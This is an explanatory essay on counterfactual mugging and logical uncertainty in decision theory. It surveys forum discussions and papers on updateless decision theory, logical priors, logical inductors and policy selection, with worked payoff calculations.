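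So you can hold Q's parity fixed across the two cases and still have good reason to choose "odd". You know the parity is the same in both, but not for certain which parity. In the updateless calculation, the 0.495 comes from Q being odd in both cases, and the 0.005 comes from Q being even in both.

Another commenter used the symmetry to argue for "odd" directly. If your counterpart decides as you do, with "even" and "odd" swapped, then choosing "odd" for their sheet means they choose "even" for yours, which matches your display.

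The same three calculations apply even if Q is not mathematical. One reader replaced the formula with a coin shaken in a sealed box, and the calculator with a scanner that sometimes makes mistakes. The coin lands the same way in both cases, and only the scanner's display differs. Someone replied that they saw no relevant difference, since you could put the formula in the box and count the person typing it into a calculator as part of the scanner.

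### How did the predictor choose the case?

The commenter who insisted on a fixed parity also did the calculation from the standpoint of someone who has not yet seen any reading, and still found a tie. In this version, the predictor visits one of the 100 runs at random, and the instruction it receives there applies to every sheet with the opposite display. If whoever it visits passes on their own reading, there is a 99% chance that all 100 sheets end up correct and a 1% chance that none do. That averages 99 correct answers, the same number as leaving the sheets alone.

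The commenter compared this to an urn containing 99 white balls and one black one. You want white balls, and you may draw one ball at random. If you do, every ball becomes the colour you drew. On average you end up with 99 white balls whether or not you draw.

Nesov replied that the average should be 50, not 99. He assumed that the instruction for the "odd" sheets would be "even" whatever Q was. Every sheet would then read "even", so all 100 would be correct if Q was even and none if it was odd. The commenter had not considered this policy because it seemed too stupid to be what anyone meant.

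Nesov and the commenter were describing different predictors. Nesov's always consults the version of you that saw "even", including when Q is odd and that version is rare. The commenter's predictor samples runs in proportion to how common they are, so it usually finds a version of you whose calculator is right.

Each of the three original answers is correct for some predictor, even if you judge them all as you would before seeing any reading. The table gives the weight behind each choice when the predictor visits someone who saw "even" and asks about "odd".

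| What the predictor does | Weight for "even" | Weight for "odd" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a run at random and lets you fill in one sheet with the opposite display | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | "even" |
| Visits a run at random and lets you fill in every sheet with the opposite display | 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.00495 | 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00495 | Tie |
| Always visits someone who saw "even" and lets them fill in every sheet where the display was "odd" | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | "odd" |

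Nesov's wording rules out the first of these predictors, because he said that your choice covers every possible case that fits the description, but it doesn't clearly decide between the other two. If the calculator runs only once, though, the predictor has no set of runs to sample. When the calculator displays "odd", the predictor works out what you would have chosen after "even", much as it does in counterfactual mugging. This is the third predictor, and it supports Nesov's answer.

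When a commenter asked how the predictor had picked the case, someone replied that the answer did depend on this, but that readers should treat the rule as unknown because the problem didn't state it. The reply gave the example of a predictor that always appeared when you saw "even" and had eaten pasta for breakfast. This is reasonable advice for someone facing the predictor, but it means the 99% accuracy figure alone can't determine what to choose.

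*Updating Probabilities* (2014) examines the same difficulty in the Monty Hall puzzle. You choose one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show you a goat. Suppose the host always opens a door that you didn't choose and that has a goat behind it, picking at random if there are two. Your door then keeps its one-third chance of hiding the car, and the other closed door has a two-thirds chance. If you cross out the open door without considering how the host chose it, the two that remain seem equally likely to hide the car.

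*Updating Probabilities* calls the three possible positions of the car the "naive space". The "sophisticated space" also includes what the host would have said in every circumstance. Ordinary updating gives the right answer in the sophisticated space, but you may not know the probabilities you need for it, or may realise only afterwards that you needed them. In Counterfactual Calculation, a list of Q's possible parities and the calculator's possible displays is a naive space, because it leaves out how the predictor decides whom to visit and what to ask.

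The predictor's rule can also change what you should write on your own sheet. If the predictor was always going to ask about the opposite display, you learn nothing new from the question and should stay 99% sure that Q is even. Suppose instead that the predictor ran the calculator a second time and would have told you the result whatever it was. Hearing "odd" is then like pressing the button twice and getting both answers, so the readings cancel out and your probability that Q is even returns to one half.

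It also matters how the display came to be different. A commenter suggested choosing "even" if the predictor changes only the display, and "odd" if it corrects an error inside the calculator. In the first case, the "odd" display carries no information about Q, so your own reading is your only evidence. This resembles computer scientist Judea Pearl's treatment of counterfactuals, in which you set one quantity by hand and cut its connection to its usual causes. Nesov was instead asking about every possible case where the display is "odd", including those where the calculator is working correctly.

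### A proof against an old calculator

In Counterfactual Proof, a variant from the comments, your evidence is much better than your counterpart's. You use a method that is wrong once in a trillion times and find that Q is even. In the other case, your counterpart has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it displays "odd". The predictor again lets you decide what goes on your counterpart's sheet.

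According to the comment, an updateless agent still goes with the calculator. From before either of you found an answer, the calculation is

"even": 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

"odd": 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

The proof doesn't appear in the counterfactual case. The old calculator is right nine times out of ten, so the agent chooses "odd" for the sheet there, though it is almost certain that "even" is right for its own.

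The variant also shows that the second calculation ended in a tie only because you and your counterpart had equally reliable calculators, so your readings cancelled out. If you weight your present confidence in the proof by how often the old calculator would display "odd", "even" gets about 0.1 and "odd" gets about 0.0000000000009. Someone who combines the evidence from the two cases this way will choose "even", at odds of more than a hundred billion to one.

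Ignoring a nearly certain proof because your counterpart doesn't have it seems perverse, but the updateless calculation assumes that, whether Q is even or odd, the predictor will consult the version of you that proved "even". If Q is odd, that version exists only because of a one-in-a-trillion mistake, and the predictor has deliberately chosen to consult a version of you that got the answer wrong.

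Suppose the predictor instead consults whatever version of you would have used the reliable method on the same Q. If Q is odd, this person will almost certainly have proved "odd". An updateless agent would pass on the result of the proof, because that is the best policy judged from before any calculation. This policy makes the other sheet correct in all but one case in a trillion, while following the old calculator would make it correct only 90% of the time. The agent would reject the proof only if the predictor chose whom to consult in a way that made what that person proved independent of what is true.

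### Where does a result count as knowledge?

The comment that proposed the variant drew a general lesson from it: "Knowledge seems to apply only to the event that produced it". An event here is a set of possible cases, such as all those in which the calculator displays "even". If Q initially has a 50% chance of being even, it is even in 99% of the cases in that set, but in only 1% of the cases in the set where the calculator displays "odd". On this view, your 99% confidence describes the first set, and it is a mistake to carry it over to the second.

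Nesov distinguished observational knowledge, which you get by looking at a calculator's display, from logical knowledge, which you get by thinking something through. He wanted to know why observational knowledge works in your own case but seems to fail in the counterfactual one, and whether logical knowledge could fail too. An updateless agent doesn't need an answer, since it uses a reading only to decide how to bet. But Nesov felt that this left out the obvious sense in which you know the result once you have looked at the display.

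An obvious reply is that mathematics is the same in every case. If Q is even, it is even whatever any calculator displays, so someone who knows that Q is even can use that fact in every case.

This reply conflates whether a truth is necessary with how someone knows it, which Kripke separates in *Naming and Necessity*. A truth is necessary if it could not have been otherwise, but we can still learn it from experience. For example, if a computer reports that a number is prime and nobody has checked, we believe the report because of what we know about physics and how the machine works, even though the number could not have failed to be prime. Similarly, Q's parity is the same in every case, but the calculator displayed the answer that convinced you in only some of them.

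Working Q out yourself leaves some of the same uncertainty as using a calculator. Kripke points out that you may have made a mistake in a calculation or in following a proof in a mathematics book. One commenter on Nesov's thought experiment applied this even to 2 + 2, since you rely on a fallible brain whether you picture two pairs of dots or check a formal proof line by line in your head. The commenter thought that if another version of you got a different answer from their brain, you would want their sheet to show that answer, and asked what was left of logical knowledge once you set aside everything observational. Another commenter saw logical and observational knowledge as extremes on one scale, because in practice you only ever observe the results of your own reasoning.

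This is a good reason not to draw a sharp line between calculators and proofs, but it doesn't show that knowledge gained in one case applies only to that case. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees and you trust it, you will naturally think that it would have been faulty if it had read 30. You are using a reading from one case to judge another in which you never got that reading. Similarly, after seeing "even", you can be 99% sure that the calculator would have been wrong if it had displayed "odd", because the correct answer is the same in both cases and evidence about it applies to both.

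The principle is too strong as a claim about what you know, but it works better as advice about what to tell Nesov's predictor. Given what you know now, "even" is very probably the right answer for the other sheet. But a policy of saying "even" after seeing "even" does badly if the predictor will consult you whether or not your display is right. You can accept both points and still not know which should decide your choice. The same question arises in counterfactual mugging once you know the digit.

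If Q is even, a more reliable calculator displays "odd" in fewer cases, and a perfect one never does. You then have no sheet to fill in, and, as a commenter noted, you can satisfy a request about an empty set of cases by doing nothing. But before you read the display, a perfect calculator still had a one-half chance of showing "odd", entirely because Q might be odd, so an updateless agent would still choose "odd".

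Even when the calculator was only 99% reliable, 0.495 of the 0.5 chance of an "odd" display came from the possibility that Q was odd. You are now 99% sure that Q is even, and if it is, those cases were never mathematically possible. With a perfect calculator you would be certain that they were impossible, as you are when you have correctly calculated an even digit of pi and the predictor asks for $100.

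## Can one decision procedure calculate for bets and still pay the predictor?

The goal in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* is an agent that pays the predictor but still calculates the digit before an ordinary bet. The workshop's participants wanted both answers to follow from a single rule. A list of exceptions could also produce both, but someone would have to foresee every problem the agent might meet.

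### Giving weight to a false theory

Such a rule needs a logical prior that an agent can compute with. Suppose the coin is the billionth digit of pi. Adding the statement "the digit is even" to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, gives the even theory. Adding "the digit is odd" instead gives the odd theory. One of these theories contradicts itself, but proving this takes so long that an agent with little computing power can't tell which one. Its prior should give each theory a weight of one half.

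Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano already had a way of assigning probabilities to consistent theories. You start with no axioms and go through all possible statements in turn. If the theory so far proves or refutes a statement, you skip it. Otherwise, you add either the statement or its negation at random. Once the theory contains arithmetic, this process can never add a false statement about a digit of pi. The workshop participants therefore relaxed the consistency requirement and rejected a theory only if it had a *short* proof of a contradiction.

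This failed because the process can get stuck. Suppose the relaxed test looks only for contradictions that can be proved in at most 100 steps, and the theory so far has none. Adding some statement might lead to a contradiction in 80 steps, and adding its negation might lead to one in 90. Under the original test this couldn't happen, because you could join the two proofs to show that the theory was already contradictory. But the joined proof has about 170 steps, so the relaxed test accepts the theory and then rejects both ways of extending it. The participants considered adjusting the earlier probabilities, but a statement's probability might then swing back and forth forever.

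In their next attempt, they gave every theory a quality score, which is the chance that it meets a randomly chosen requirement of consistency. Consistent theories score 1, and a theory with a well-hidden contradiction can come close. The quality of a statement is the highest quality of any complete theory that contains it. A statement A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" scores as high as A alone.

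Under this definition, A can imply both B and its opposite. Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, so you can add either "Peano arithmetic is consistent" or "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. Both additions score 1, so Peano arithmetic would counterfactually imply both. A predictor can't use this definition to determine whether you would have paid, because the answer could be both "yes" and "no".

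The participants had more success when they sampled proofs at random. You generate proofs, with short ones more likely than long ones, discard the invalid ones, and look for proofs of statements such as "if the agent does this, the payoff is $100". The probability of a payoff, given an act, is that payoff's share of the proofs that connect the act to some payoff. This resembles the rule that the predictor should believe the shorter proof, except that it gives each conclusion a probability instead of accepting only one. The shares add up to 1 even in a theory that contradicts itself, and you can estimate them as precisely as you like from a finite sample.

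Soares and Fallenstein show why the length of a proof matters in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. They examine a procedure that looks for the best outcome that Peano arithmetic can prove to follow from some act, however long the proof. Suppose it judges a program that always outputs "low", where "high", "medium" and "low" would earn 3, 2 and 1. The program never outputs "medium", so Peano arithmetic proves that if it did, it would earn 3. If the procedure considers "medium" before "high", it names "medium" as the best act.

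The procedure doesn't make this mistake when it evaluates its own acts, but the argument for this assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. One of the two theories about pi is inconsistent, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Sensible and absurd conclusions in that theory differ only in the length of their proofs.

### Choosing a program instead of an answer

An agent with this prior still bets badly if it chooses its answer directly. In the ordinary bet, the odd theory has a short proof that accepting wins $10,000, and the even theory has a short proof that accepting loses $100. The agent therefore accepts without calculating, although calculating first would be worth $50 more. It overlooks this because it compares only the outputs "accept" and "decline", and not the option "calculate the digit, then decide".

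Wei Dai sketched a remedy in January 2011, which he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. His example was a prisoner's dilemma between two updateless programs. One must answer within 10^100 steps, and the other has vastly longer. The program with more time is likely to simulate its opponent while deciding what to do, and so learn the opponent's answer. It then treats that answer as fixed and defects. Dai thought the program with less time should turn itself into a new program, which cooperates only if the opponent also turns into that program before a deadline.

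Under earlier versions of updateless decision theory, an agent chooses an act or a policy. Under Dai's new version, UDT2, it chooses which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. When Dai reposted the idea, he said he wasn't very happy with it.

The workshop notes adopt the choice of program but not the choice of thinking time. They call the result UDT1.5 rather than giving it a whole version number, because it might turn out to be wrong.

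1. Give weights to a collection of theories, which may be incomplete or contradictory.
2. For each program B that the agent might run, pick a theory at random according to the weights, and then pick a random valid proof in that theory. Keep the proof only if it shows that running B leads to some particular payoff. Repeat this to estimate how likely each payoff is.
3. Find a program with roughly the highest expected payoff, run it, and output whatever it outputs.

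Write wᵢ for the weight of theory i, and sᵢ(B, u) for the chance that a random valid proof in that theory shows "if the agent runs B, the payoff is u". The probability of payoff u, if the agent runs B, is then

Σᵢ wᵢ × sᵢ(B, u) / Σᵢ Σᵥ wᵢ × sᵢ(B, v),

where v ranges over all possible payoffs.

### Both problems by hand

According to the notes, UDT1.5 pays in the mugging and calculates before the bet if it has a suitable prior. You can check this with four programs. In the table, "yes" means accepting the bet or paying the predictor. The predictor uses altered-fact prediction, so when the digit is odd, it looks for a short proof that the agent would pay if the digit were even. The averages give the even and odd theories equal weight and count only the shortest proofs.

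| Program | Average in the ordinary bet | Average in the mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Say no | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, say yes only if odd | $5,000 | $0 |
| Calculate, say yes only if even | −$50 | $4,950 |

The best program for the bet calculates the digit and accepts only if it is odd. The odd theory has a short proof that this program wins: the digit is odd and a correct calculation returns the true digit, so the program accepts. By the same reasoning, the program declines in the even theory and loses nothing. The agent therefore runs this program. If the digit is really even, the calculation shows that, and the agent declines.

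In the mugging, this program earns nothing in either theory, because it would refuse to pay after calculating an even digit. The agent does better with a program that agrees to pay without calculating, or with one that calculates and pays if the digit is even. These two programs are worth the same, and with either one the agent hands over the $100 when the predictor asks.

So one rule can give both answers, but only if the problem description includes altered-fact prediction. If the predictor instead rewards whatever the agent's program really outputs when the digit is odd, the two columns of the table become identical, and the same agent calculates the digit and refuses to pay.

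### What proof length decides

If the digit is even, the odd theory also contains a long proof that calculates the digit step by step and gets an even result. It follows that a program that accepts the bet only when the digit is odd would decline and win nothing. The odd theory therefore proves both that this program wins $10,000 and that it wins $0.

Suppose each extra line halves the chance of sampling a proof. If the general argument takes 20 lines and the step-by-step calculation takes 22, the general argument gets four-fifths of the probability, so the program is worth $8,000 under the odd theory. If the calculation takes 18 lines, the shares are reversed and the value falls to $2,000. For the billionth digit of pi, the step-by-step proof is so long that it gets almost no probability. The odd theory then treats the calculation as returning an odd digit, although the real calculation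 never would.

The general argument also depends on a short proof that the agent's code correctly calculates digits of pi. If the code is so obscure that no such proof exists, the shortest way to find its output may be to work through it line by line. That gives an even digit in both theories. The program that accepts only odd digits then appears to decline every time and earn an average of zero, so the agent prefers to accept the bet without calculating the digit.

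UDT1.5 pools the proofs from all the theories before it works out the shares, so a theory also counts for more if its proofs are shorter. In the mugging, the proof that the agent wins has to cover the predictor's reasoning as well as the agent's, so it may be longer than the proof that the agent loses. With the halving rule, a proof that is seven lines longer counts only 1/128 as much. The $10,000 prize then counts for about $78 against a loss of $100, and the agent refuses to pay. You could avoid this by working out the shares within each theory before applying the weights.

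The payoffs also need an upper limit. A contradictory theory proves every statement about the payoff, including that it is arbitrarily large. Each of those proofs may be very unlikely to come up, but a large enough payoff would still dominate the average.

### Procedures that use the current estimate

Later proposals mostly replace sampled proofs with a logical inductor, the market of traders that Garrabrant and others described in 2016. As Yuan explains, an inductor receives a slow stream of proved statements and eventually learns to give true statements high probabilities long before their proofs arrive. Its probability for "the digit is even" might therefore start near one half and rise towards 1 as it runs.

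The obvious way to use an inductor is to choose the act that looks best at the latest prices. This works well for the bet, which the agent declines once the price of "odd" falls below 1/101. In the mugging, the agent learns from the same prices that the digit is even, so it sees no benefit in paying. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) points out that an agent following a proposal called asymptotic decision theory refuses to pay for this reason.

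*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar problem that doesn't require imagining false arithmetic. An agent can take $5 or $10. It knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would take the $5 if the bit were 0.

Suppose the reward is $100 and the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An agent that takes $5 when the bit is 0 and $10 when it is 1 averages (5 + 110)/2 = $57.50. An agent that uses its current estimates learns to take the $10 almost every time and averages about $10. When the bit is 0, taking less earns it no reward, and when the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done with a 0. Before it knows the bit, it may want to commit to taking the $5 when the bit is 0, so its decision procedure is not reflectively consistent.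 The post compares taking the $5 to accepting a small loss to keep a secret, much as Alice does when she hides a low card.

An agent with ordinary probabilities could go back to its prior and choose a policy from there. An inductor's early prices don't work like an ordinary prior, because its later prices don't come from updating the early ones on evidence. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors* describes an attempt to get a proper prior from an inductor that has seen no proofs. Such an inductor is uncertain about which mathematical theory is true, but not about the digits of pi. A short program can produce all the digits, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe, so a powerful inductor that favours simple sequences gives the true digits most of the probability. The post concludes that uncertainty about which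 theory is true is different from uncertainty about what a calculation will return, and that counterfactual mugging depends on the second kind.

### Averaging over many digits

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* gets an agent to pay by placing the mugging in an endless series, with a new digit of pi in each round. If half the digits are even, always paying earns more on average than always refusing.

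Its procedure, average decision theory, starts with a finite list of strategies and a small tolerance ε. In each round, the agent calculates what each strategy would have averaged over the rounds so far. It keeps the strategy it used last time unless another one's average is more than ε higher. The tolerance stops the agent from switching back and forth forever between strategies that are almost equally good.

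This procedure can also handle ordinary bets on successive digits. Calculating before betting adds $50 a round, and the agent learns to do it if that strategy is on its list and ε is less than $50. In a series of muggings with altered-fact prediction, calculating first earns nothing on average, and the agent learns to pay.

The post proves that the agent's long-run average comes within ε of the best strategy on the list, under two conditions. Each strategy's average must converge, and early mistakes must not affect an agent's long-run average once it follows a fixed strategy. Once all the averages have nearly stopped changing, no other strategy can pull ahead by more than ε, so the agent stops switching. By the second condition, its long-run average is then the same as if it had always used that strategy.

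The theorem assumes that the agent can correctly calculate what it would have earned with each strategy. In the mugging, this includes what the predictor would have done, so the post takes logical counterfactuals for granted. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to digits of pi, because nobody has proved that the share of even digits converges to a limit.

The choice of series also affects what the agent does. If you keep only the rounds in which the digit is even, paying averages −$100 and refusing averages $0, so the agent refuses, even though the request it faces is the same. A commenter suggested that averaging gives the agent artificial uncertainty about logic. The post's author thought averaging was more like pretending not to know which problem in the series you are facing.

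### An early stage chooses the policy

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017) drops the average and divides the agent's thinking into two stages. The agent first runs a logical inductor briefly and uses the early prices to choose a policy, a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and outputs an act. It then runs the inductor for much longer, gives the later prices to the policy, and does what the policy outputs.

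One policy can cover both problems. The agent pays if the predictor asks for $100, and accepts the ordinary bet if the later price of "odd" is above 1/101 and declines it otherwise. Suppose the agent expects to face each problem once, the early price of "odd" is one half, and the later prices will be close to 0 or 1. This policy is worth about $4,950 + $5,000 = $9,950. A policy that ignores the later prices in both problems is worth $9,900, and one that acts on them in both is worth about $5,000. The agent therefore chooses the first policy at the early stage. When the later prices show that the digit is even, it pays the predictor and declines the bet.

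Demski argues that an agent of this kind eventually learns to pay, as long as the digit is too hard for the early stage to calculate. If the early stage can calculate the digit, it chooses a policy of refusing to pay, so the result depends on how early that stage is.

The list of policies must keep growing so that the best one eventually appears on it, but it can't grow too fast. If the agent compares a huge number of policies using poor estimates, the market has probably overrated the one that looks best. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can find the top-ranked policies and profit by betting that they will do worse than expected, which corrects the prices.

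The procedure fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. To keep its estimates accurate, the agent occasionally tries a policy at random. A troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent is making one of these trials, so crossing on purpose is safe. Demski was fairly sure that the agent would still eventually prove that crossing is dangerous, and then cross only in random trials. Making the early stage slower would only delay this. He had not checked the proof in detail.

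He called policy selection a "dirty trick", although he knew of no other approach that solved as many problems at once. One of his worries was that the agent can't spend more time deciding which policy to use after the early stage has chosen one. The chosen policy might be able to identify a better policy and copy it, but nothing in the procedure ensures this.

### Can the predictor change the calculation?

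*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, questions whether a predictor could carry out altered-fact prediction on a powerful inductor. In its example, the predictor pays $2 if a distant binary digit of pi has one value, provided the agent would pay $1 if it had the other. An inductor that has seen enough of pi's earlier digits is almost certain of the distant one. If the digit has the winning value, the agent values a policy of paying at almost $2, because it is nearly certain that nobody will really ask for the $1, so it adopts the policy and wins $2. If the digit has the losing value, the agent values the same policy at about −$1, so it refuses and loses nothing.

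This is the familiar strategy of paying only when your calculation contradicts the predictor, so it works only if the predictor doesn't change the calculation. The post argues that changing it would be very difficult. Some of an inductor's traders calculate pi by well-known methods, and others use encrypted programs, random simulations, or programs that report an error if anyone tampers with them. To make them all agree on a false digit, the predictor would have to falsify more and more of mathematics.

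If the predictor changed only the calculations it could recognise, an inductor whose traders calculate the digit in obscure ways would win the $2, while one with the same beliefs but recognisable methods would win nothing. As with Nesov's surgery, the prize would depend on the agent's internal workings, which the post calls unfair. An agent might still do well on this problem by choosing a policy early or rewriting itself, but the post expresses doubt that any general principle lies behind such solutions.

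The post also proves that an agent should use some information before it chooses a policy. Suppose the predictor pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided that you would pay $1 if it were 0. You may first look at another bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. If you always pay, you average 50 cents. If you look and then choose to pay only when the visible bit is 1, you average 62.5 cents. This assumes that the predictor holds the visible bit fixed when it imagines a different hidden bit. If it imagines the visible bit changing too, you do best to choose your policy before you look.

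The general proof is Good's theorem with policies in place of acts. It shows that you never expect to lose by learning something the predictor will hold fixed. But the proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't quite cover a logical inductor's prices.

### Theorems and conjectures from 2025

Demski and colleagues make a similar point with a biased coin. You watch the predictor toss it several times before the toss that counts. If that toss lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10, and if it lands tails, you receive $100 provided you would have paid after heads. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing those same practice tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and refuse if the chance of heads is above 10/11. If it averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw and pay. An updateless agent with ordinary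 probabilities does both without being told to. Demski and colleagues want an agent that treats its own calculations in the same way.

Their paper sketches proofs that updateless agents have no reason to rewrite themselves. The simplest proof assumes that the agent chooses its whole policy at once and that its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves rewriting itself, the agent has another that produces the same behaviour without rewriting. Both policies earn the same amount, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself.

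A harder theorem covers an agent that decides one act at a time and doesn't know exactly what it will do later. This theorem needs much stronger assumptions. For instance, the agent must be able to estimate how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is, like a chess player who can estimate how strong their next move will be before finding it.

The theorems assume that only outward behaviour matters. In the logical mugging in *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the prize also depends on which calculations the predictor can recognise, so the theorems don't show that an agent would be content to pay there.

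They also don't yet apply to agents that are unsure about the results of calculations. An inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so a policy that looks best at those prices may be a bad one. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto set out extra conditions that allowed a version of updateless decision theory for inductors, but Demski and colleagues describe that version as not very good.

To choose a policy for everything it might calculate, an agent needs to know how likely it is to end up with each possible set of inductor prices. This is difficult partly because a sentence that lists all of an inductor's prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for pricing these long sentences, so that each change in the inductor's prices counts as an ordinary update on new evidence. The rules are incomplete, because an inductor could satisfy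 them by being certain that its prices will never change.

Demski and colleagues suggest further requirements, for example that the expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected value of their sum. They conjecture that some set of such requirements would let an updateless agent treat calculations as it treats the practice tosses.

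## Which facts should still count as open?

An updateless agent has to judge its policies from a state of knowledge in which it hasn't yet done certain calculations. This is easy to imagine for the 10,000th digit of pi, because almost everyone starts out not knowing it. In 2009 Dai asked how far this can go, using the 10,000th positive integer, or just 0, as examples. If Nesov wouldn't pay in those cases, Dai wanted to know what was special about the digit. The difficulty of calculating it couldn't be the reason, since Nesov seemed to assume that you could do it in your head.

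In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replied that far more of your thinking depends on whether 1 is even than on the 10,000th digit of pi, though he saw this as only a difference of degree.

This explains why the predictor's task is harder with 1 than with a digit of pi. To decide whether to pay when the predictor can do that task, you also need to know how likely the rewarded case was to begin with.

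### How unlikely can the rewarded case be?

Let p be the prior chance of the case in which the predictor rewards payers. Under the formula for the original mugging, a policy of paying is worth $10,100 × p − $100, which is positive only if p is greater than 100/10,100, or about 0.99%.

The table applies the formula to people who know different amounts about the 10,000th digit, which is an 8.

| State of knowledge | Chance that the digit is odd | Value of a policy of paying |
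|---|---|---|
| Has never looked it up | 50% | $4,950 |
| Fairly sure of remembering an 8 | 10% | $910 |
| Almost sure of remembering an 8 | 1% | $1 |
| Has calculated an 8, and allows for a one-in-a-million mistake | 0.0001% | −$99.99 |

You could be all of these people at different times. You should pay, even after you calculate the digit, if you judge your policy by what you knew before you looked it up, but refuse if you judge it by what you knew after the calculation. Being updateless means sticking to one row of the table, but it doesn't determine which row.

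The threshold also gives a simple reason against paying when the mugging is based on whether 0 is odd. Few adults can remember giving "0 is odd" even a 1% chance. But a child who has just learned the words "odd" and "even" might give it a chance of one half. If an adult should follow the policy that looked best to that child, the adult should pay in this case too.

The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the prize, so larger prizes lower it. Soto's version of the mugging costs $100 and pays $1,000, so p has to be above 1/11, or about 9%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a digit of pi with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, which lowers the threshold to about 0.1%. In 2025 a forum participant imagined risking $1 for 10^100 dollars, which lowers it to about 10^−100. Nobody should be sure enough of having understood the question to put p below that, so with a large enough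 prize an updateless agent might pay when the mugging is based on almost any truth, however obvious.

### Who chose the question?

The chance of the rewarded case equals the chance that the digit is odd only if the predictor chooses its question independently of the answer, which Nesov stipulated. A predictor that knows the digits could ask only about even ones, and someone with a policy of paying would lose $100 every time, even though about half the digits of pi are odd.

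Suppose you think there is a chance z that the predictor picks questions in this way, and that otherwise it picks a digit at random. The chance of the rewarded case is (1 − z)/2. With Nesov's stakes, this is above the threshold as long as z is below 99/101, or about 98%, so you would have to be almost certain of a trick before refusing. With Soto's smaller prize, you should refuse once z is above 9/11, or about 82%.

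A participant in the 2012 discussion of logical priors thought that you can't ignore how the predictor works when the coin is logical, because its motives can affect which mathematical question it asks. They can't affect the result of a quantum coin toss. Someone asked about an agent that cares about only one world, where the world's program always makes the predictor use the millionth digit of pi. The participant said that it would depend on where the program came from. If another predictor wrote it, that predictor's motives could have affected the choice of question. If the program is just the laws of physics, the digit is as good as a coin toss, but then the laws of physics will never produce a bargain that depends on 2 + 2 being 5. The reply was that they might produce one that depends on something more complicated, which a future version of you will find just as obvious.

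Choosing the digit's position at random removes the suspicion, because the random choice serves the same purpose as the coin. Soto suggests the predictor could ask you for a random number before telling you about the game, then use the digit in that position.

Random choice also works for trivial truths. Suppose the predictor picks a number n at random from 1 to 10,000. If the nth positive integer is even, it asks you for $100, and if it is odd, it rewards you if you would have paid. It picks 10,000. You can see that 10,000 is even, but half the numbers it might have picked are odd, so if you would pay after an ordinary coin lands tails, you should pay here too. Dai's example of the 10,000th positive integer seems absurd when the predictor simply announces the number, but a random draw makes it seem quite normal. This argument doesn't apply to 0 on its own, because the predictor has no other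 numbers to draw from.

The choice may not have to be strictly random. In the 2012 discussion, someone imagined a predictor that rewards you if the digit of pi in position 10^10 is 0, 2 or 5. It picked those numbers because people have ten fingers, and it chose to reward rather than punish because of the positions of certain letters in the alphabet. The participant who distrusted the predictor's motives said they would give the reward a 30% chance if they could verify that these were the only reasons. They would do the same for the 10th digit, which anyone can look up. With Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying would be worth 0.3 × $10,000 − 0.7 × $100 = $2,930. On this view, a fact can stay open however easy it is to check, as long as the reasons for asking about it are unrelated to the answer.

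The person who imagined this predictor also proposed a second one, which carries out whichever logical mugging has the shortest description in Python. The second predictor isn't trying to take your money, but its choice isn't random either. Anyone patient enough could work out the question and its answer in advance.

### One mugging or a whole class of them

You might still treat the digit as a coin toss even if nobody chose it at random. In the discussion of Dai's bargaining problem, one participant pointed out that about half of all logical coins land each way. With a reasonable prior over the predictors you might meet, an agent does better by always paying. The participant added that using such a prior was cheating.

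The person who wanted to keep the paperclips agreed that it broke the rules, because you would be coordinating with players of other games as well as with your own counterpart. An agent that takes the whole pie does well at this kind of problem, since it gets all of every pie it is offered. Dividing all possible pies at once is a different problem with a different best answer. They accepted that you should cooperate if you can't separate this game from the others, but thought the problem description should then include that.

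If you will actually face the whole class of muggings, the argument for paying is strong. Over a thousand muggings on different digits, half of them odd, someone who always pays wins 500 × $10,000 and loses 500 × $100, for a net gain of $4.95 million. Someone who always refuses gets nothing. All of this money is real, so the argument doesn't require you to care about worlds where arithmetic is false. But if you will only ever face one mugging, the other 999 are as imaginary as a world where the 10,000th digit is odd, and you need a separate reason to care about them.

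Another commenter suggested that the other games might also be real. In a large enough collection of universes, there could be many pairs of machines in Dai's situation, with the paperclip machine in control in almost exactly half of them. A paperclip machine that hands over its universe can then expect staples machines elsewhere to do the same, so it gains real paperclips. This argument doesn't depend on the digit of pi, and would work equally well if the predictor offered the choice to the first machine it found.

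The commenter also noticed some limits to the argument. Suppose one machine wants as many paperclips and as few staples as possible, and its rival wants the reverse. If both kinds are equally common, whatever a machine gains in one universe it loses in another. The argument also assumes that what the machine wants has nothing to do with the digit, so it wouldn't work for a machine that wants pieces of paper stating that the millionth digit of pi is odd.

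It is also unclear which class a question belongs to. "Is 0 even?" could belong to a series of questions about the parity of whole numbers, half of which are odd, or about the parity of multiples of 10, which are all even.

### Paying every week for the same digit

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* uses a weekly mugging to test how long a fact can stay open. Demski's predictor says that it will return every week forever, and that if the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have brought you $10,000 for each week you would have paid after tails.

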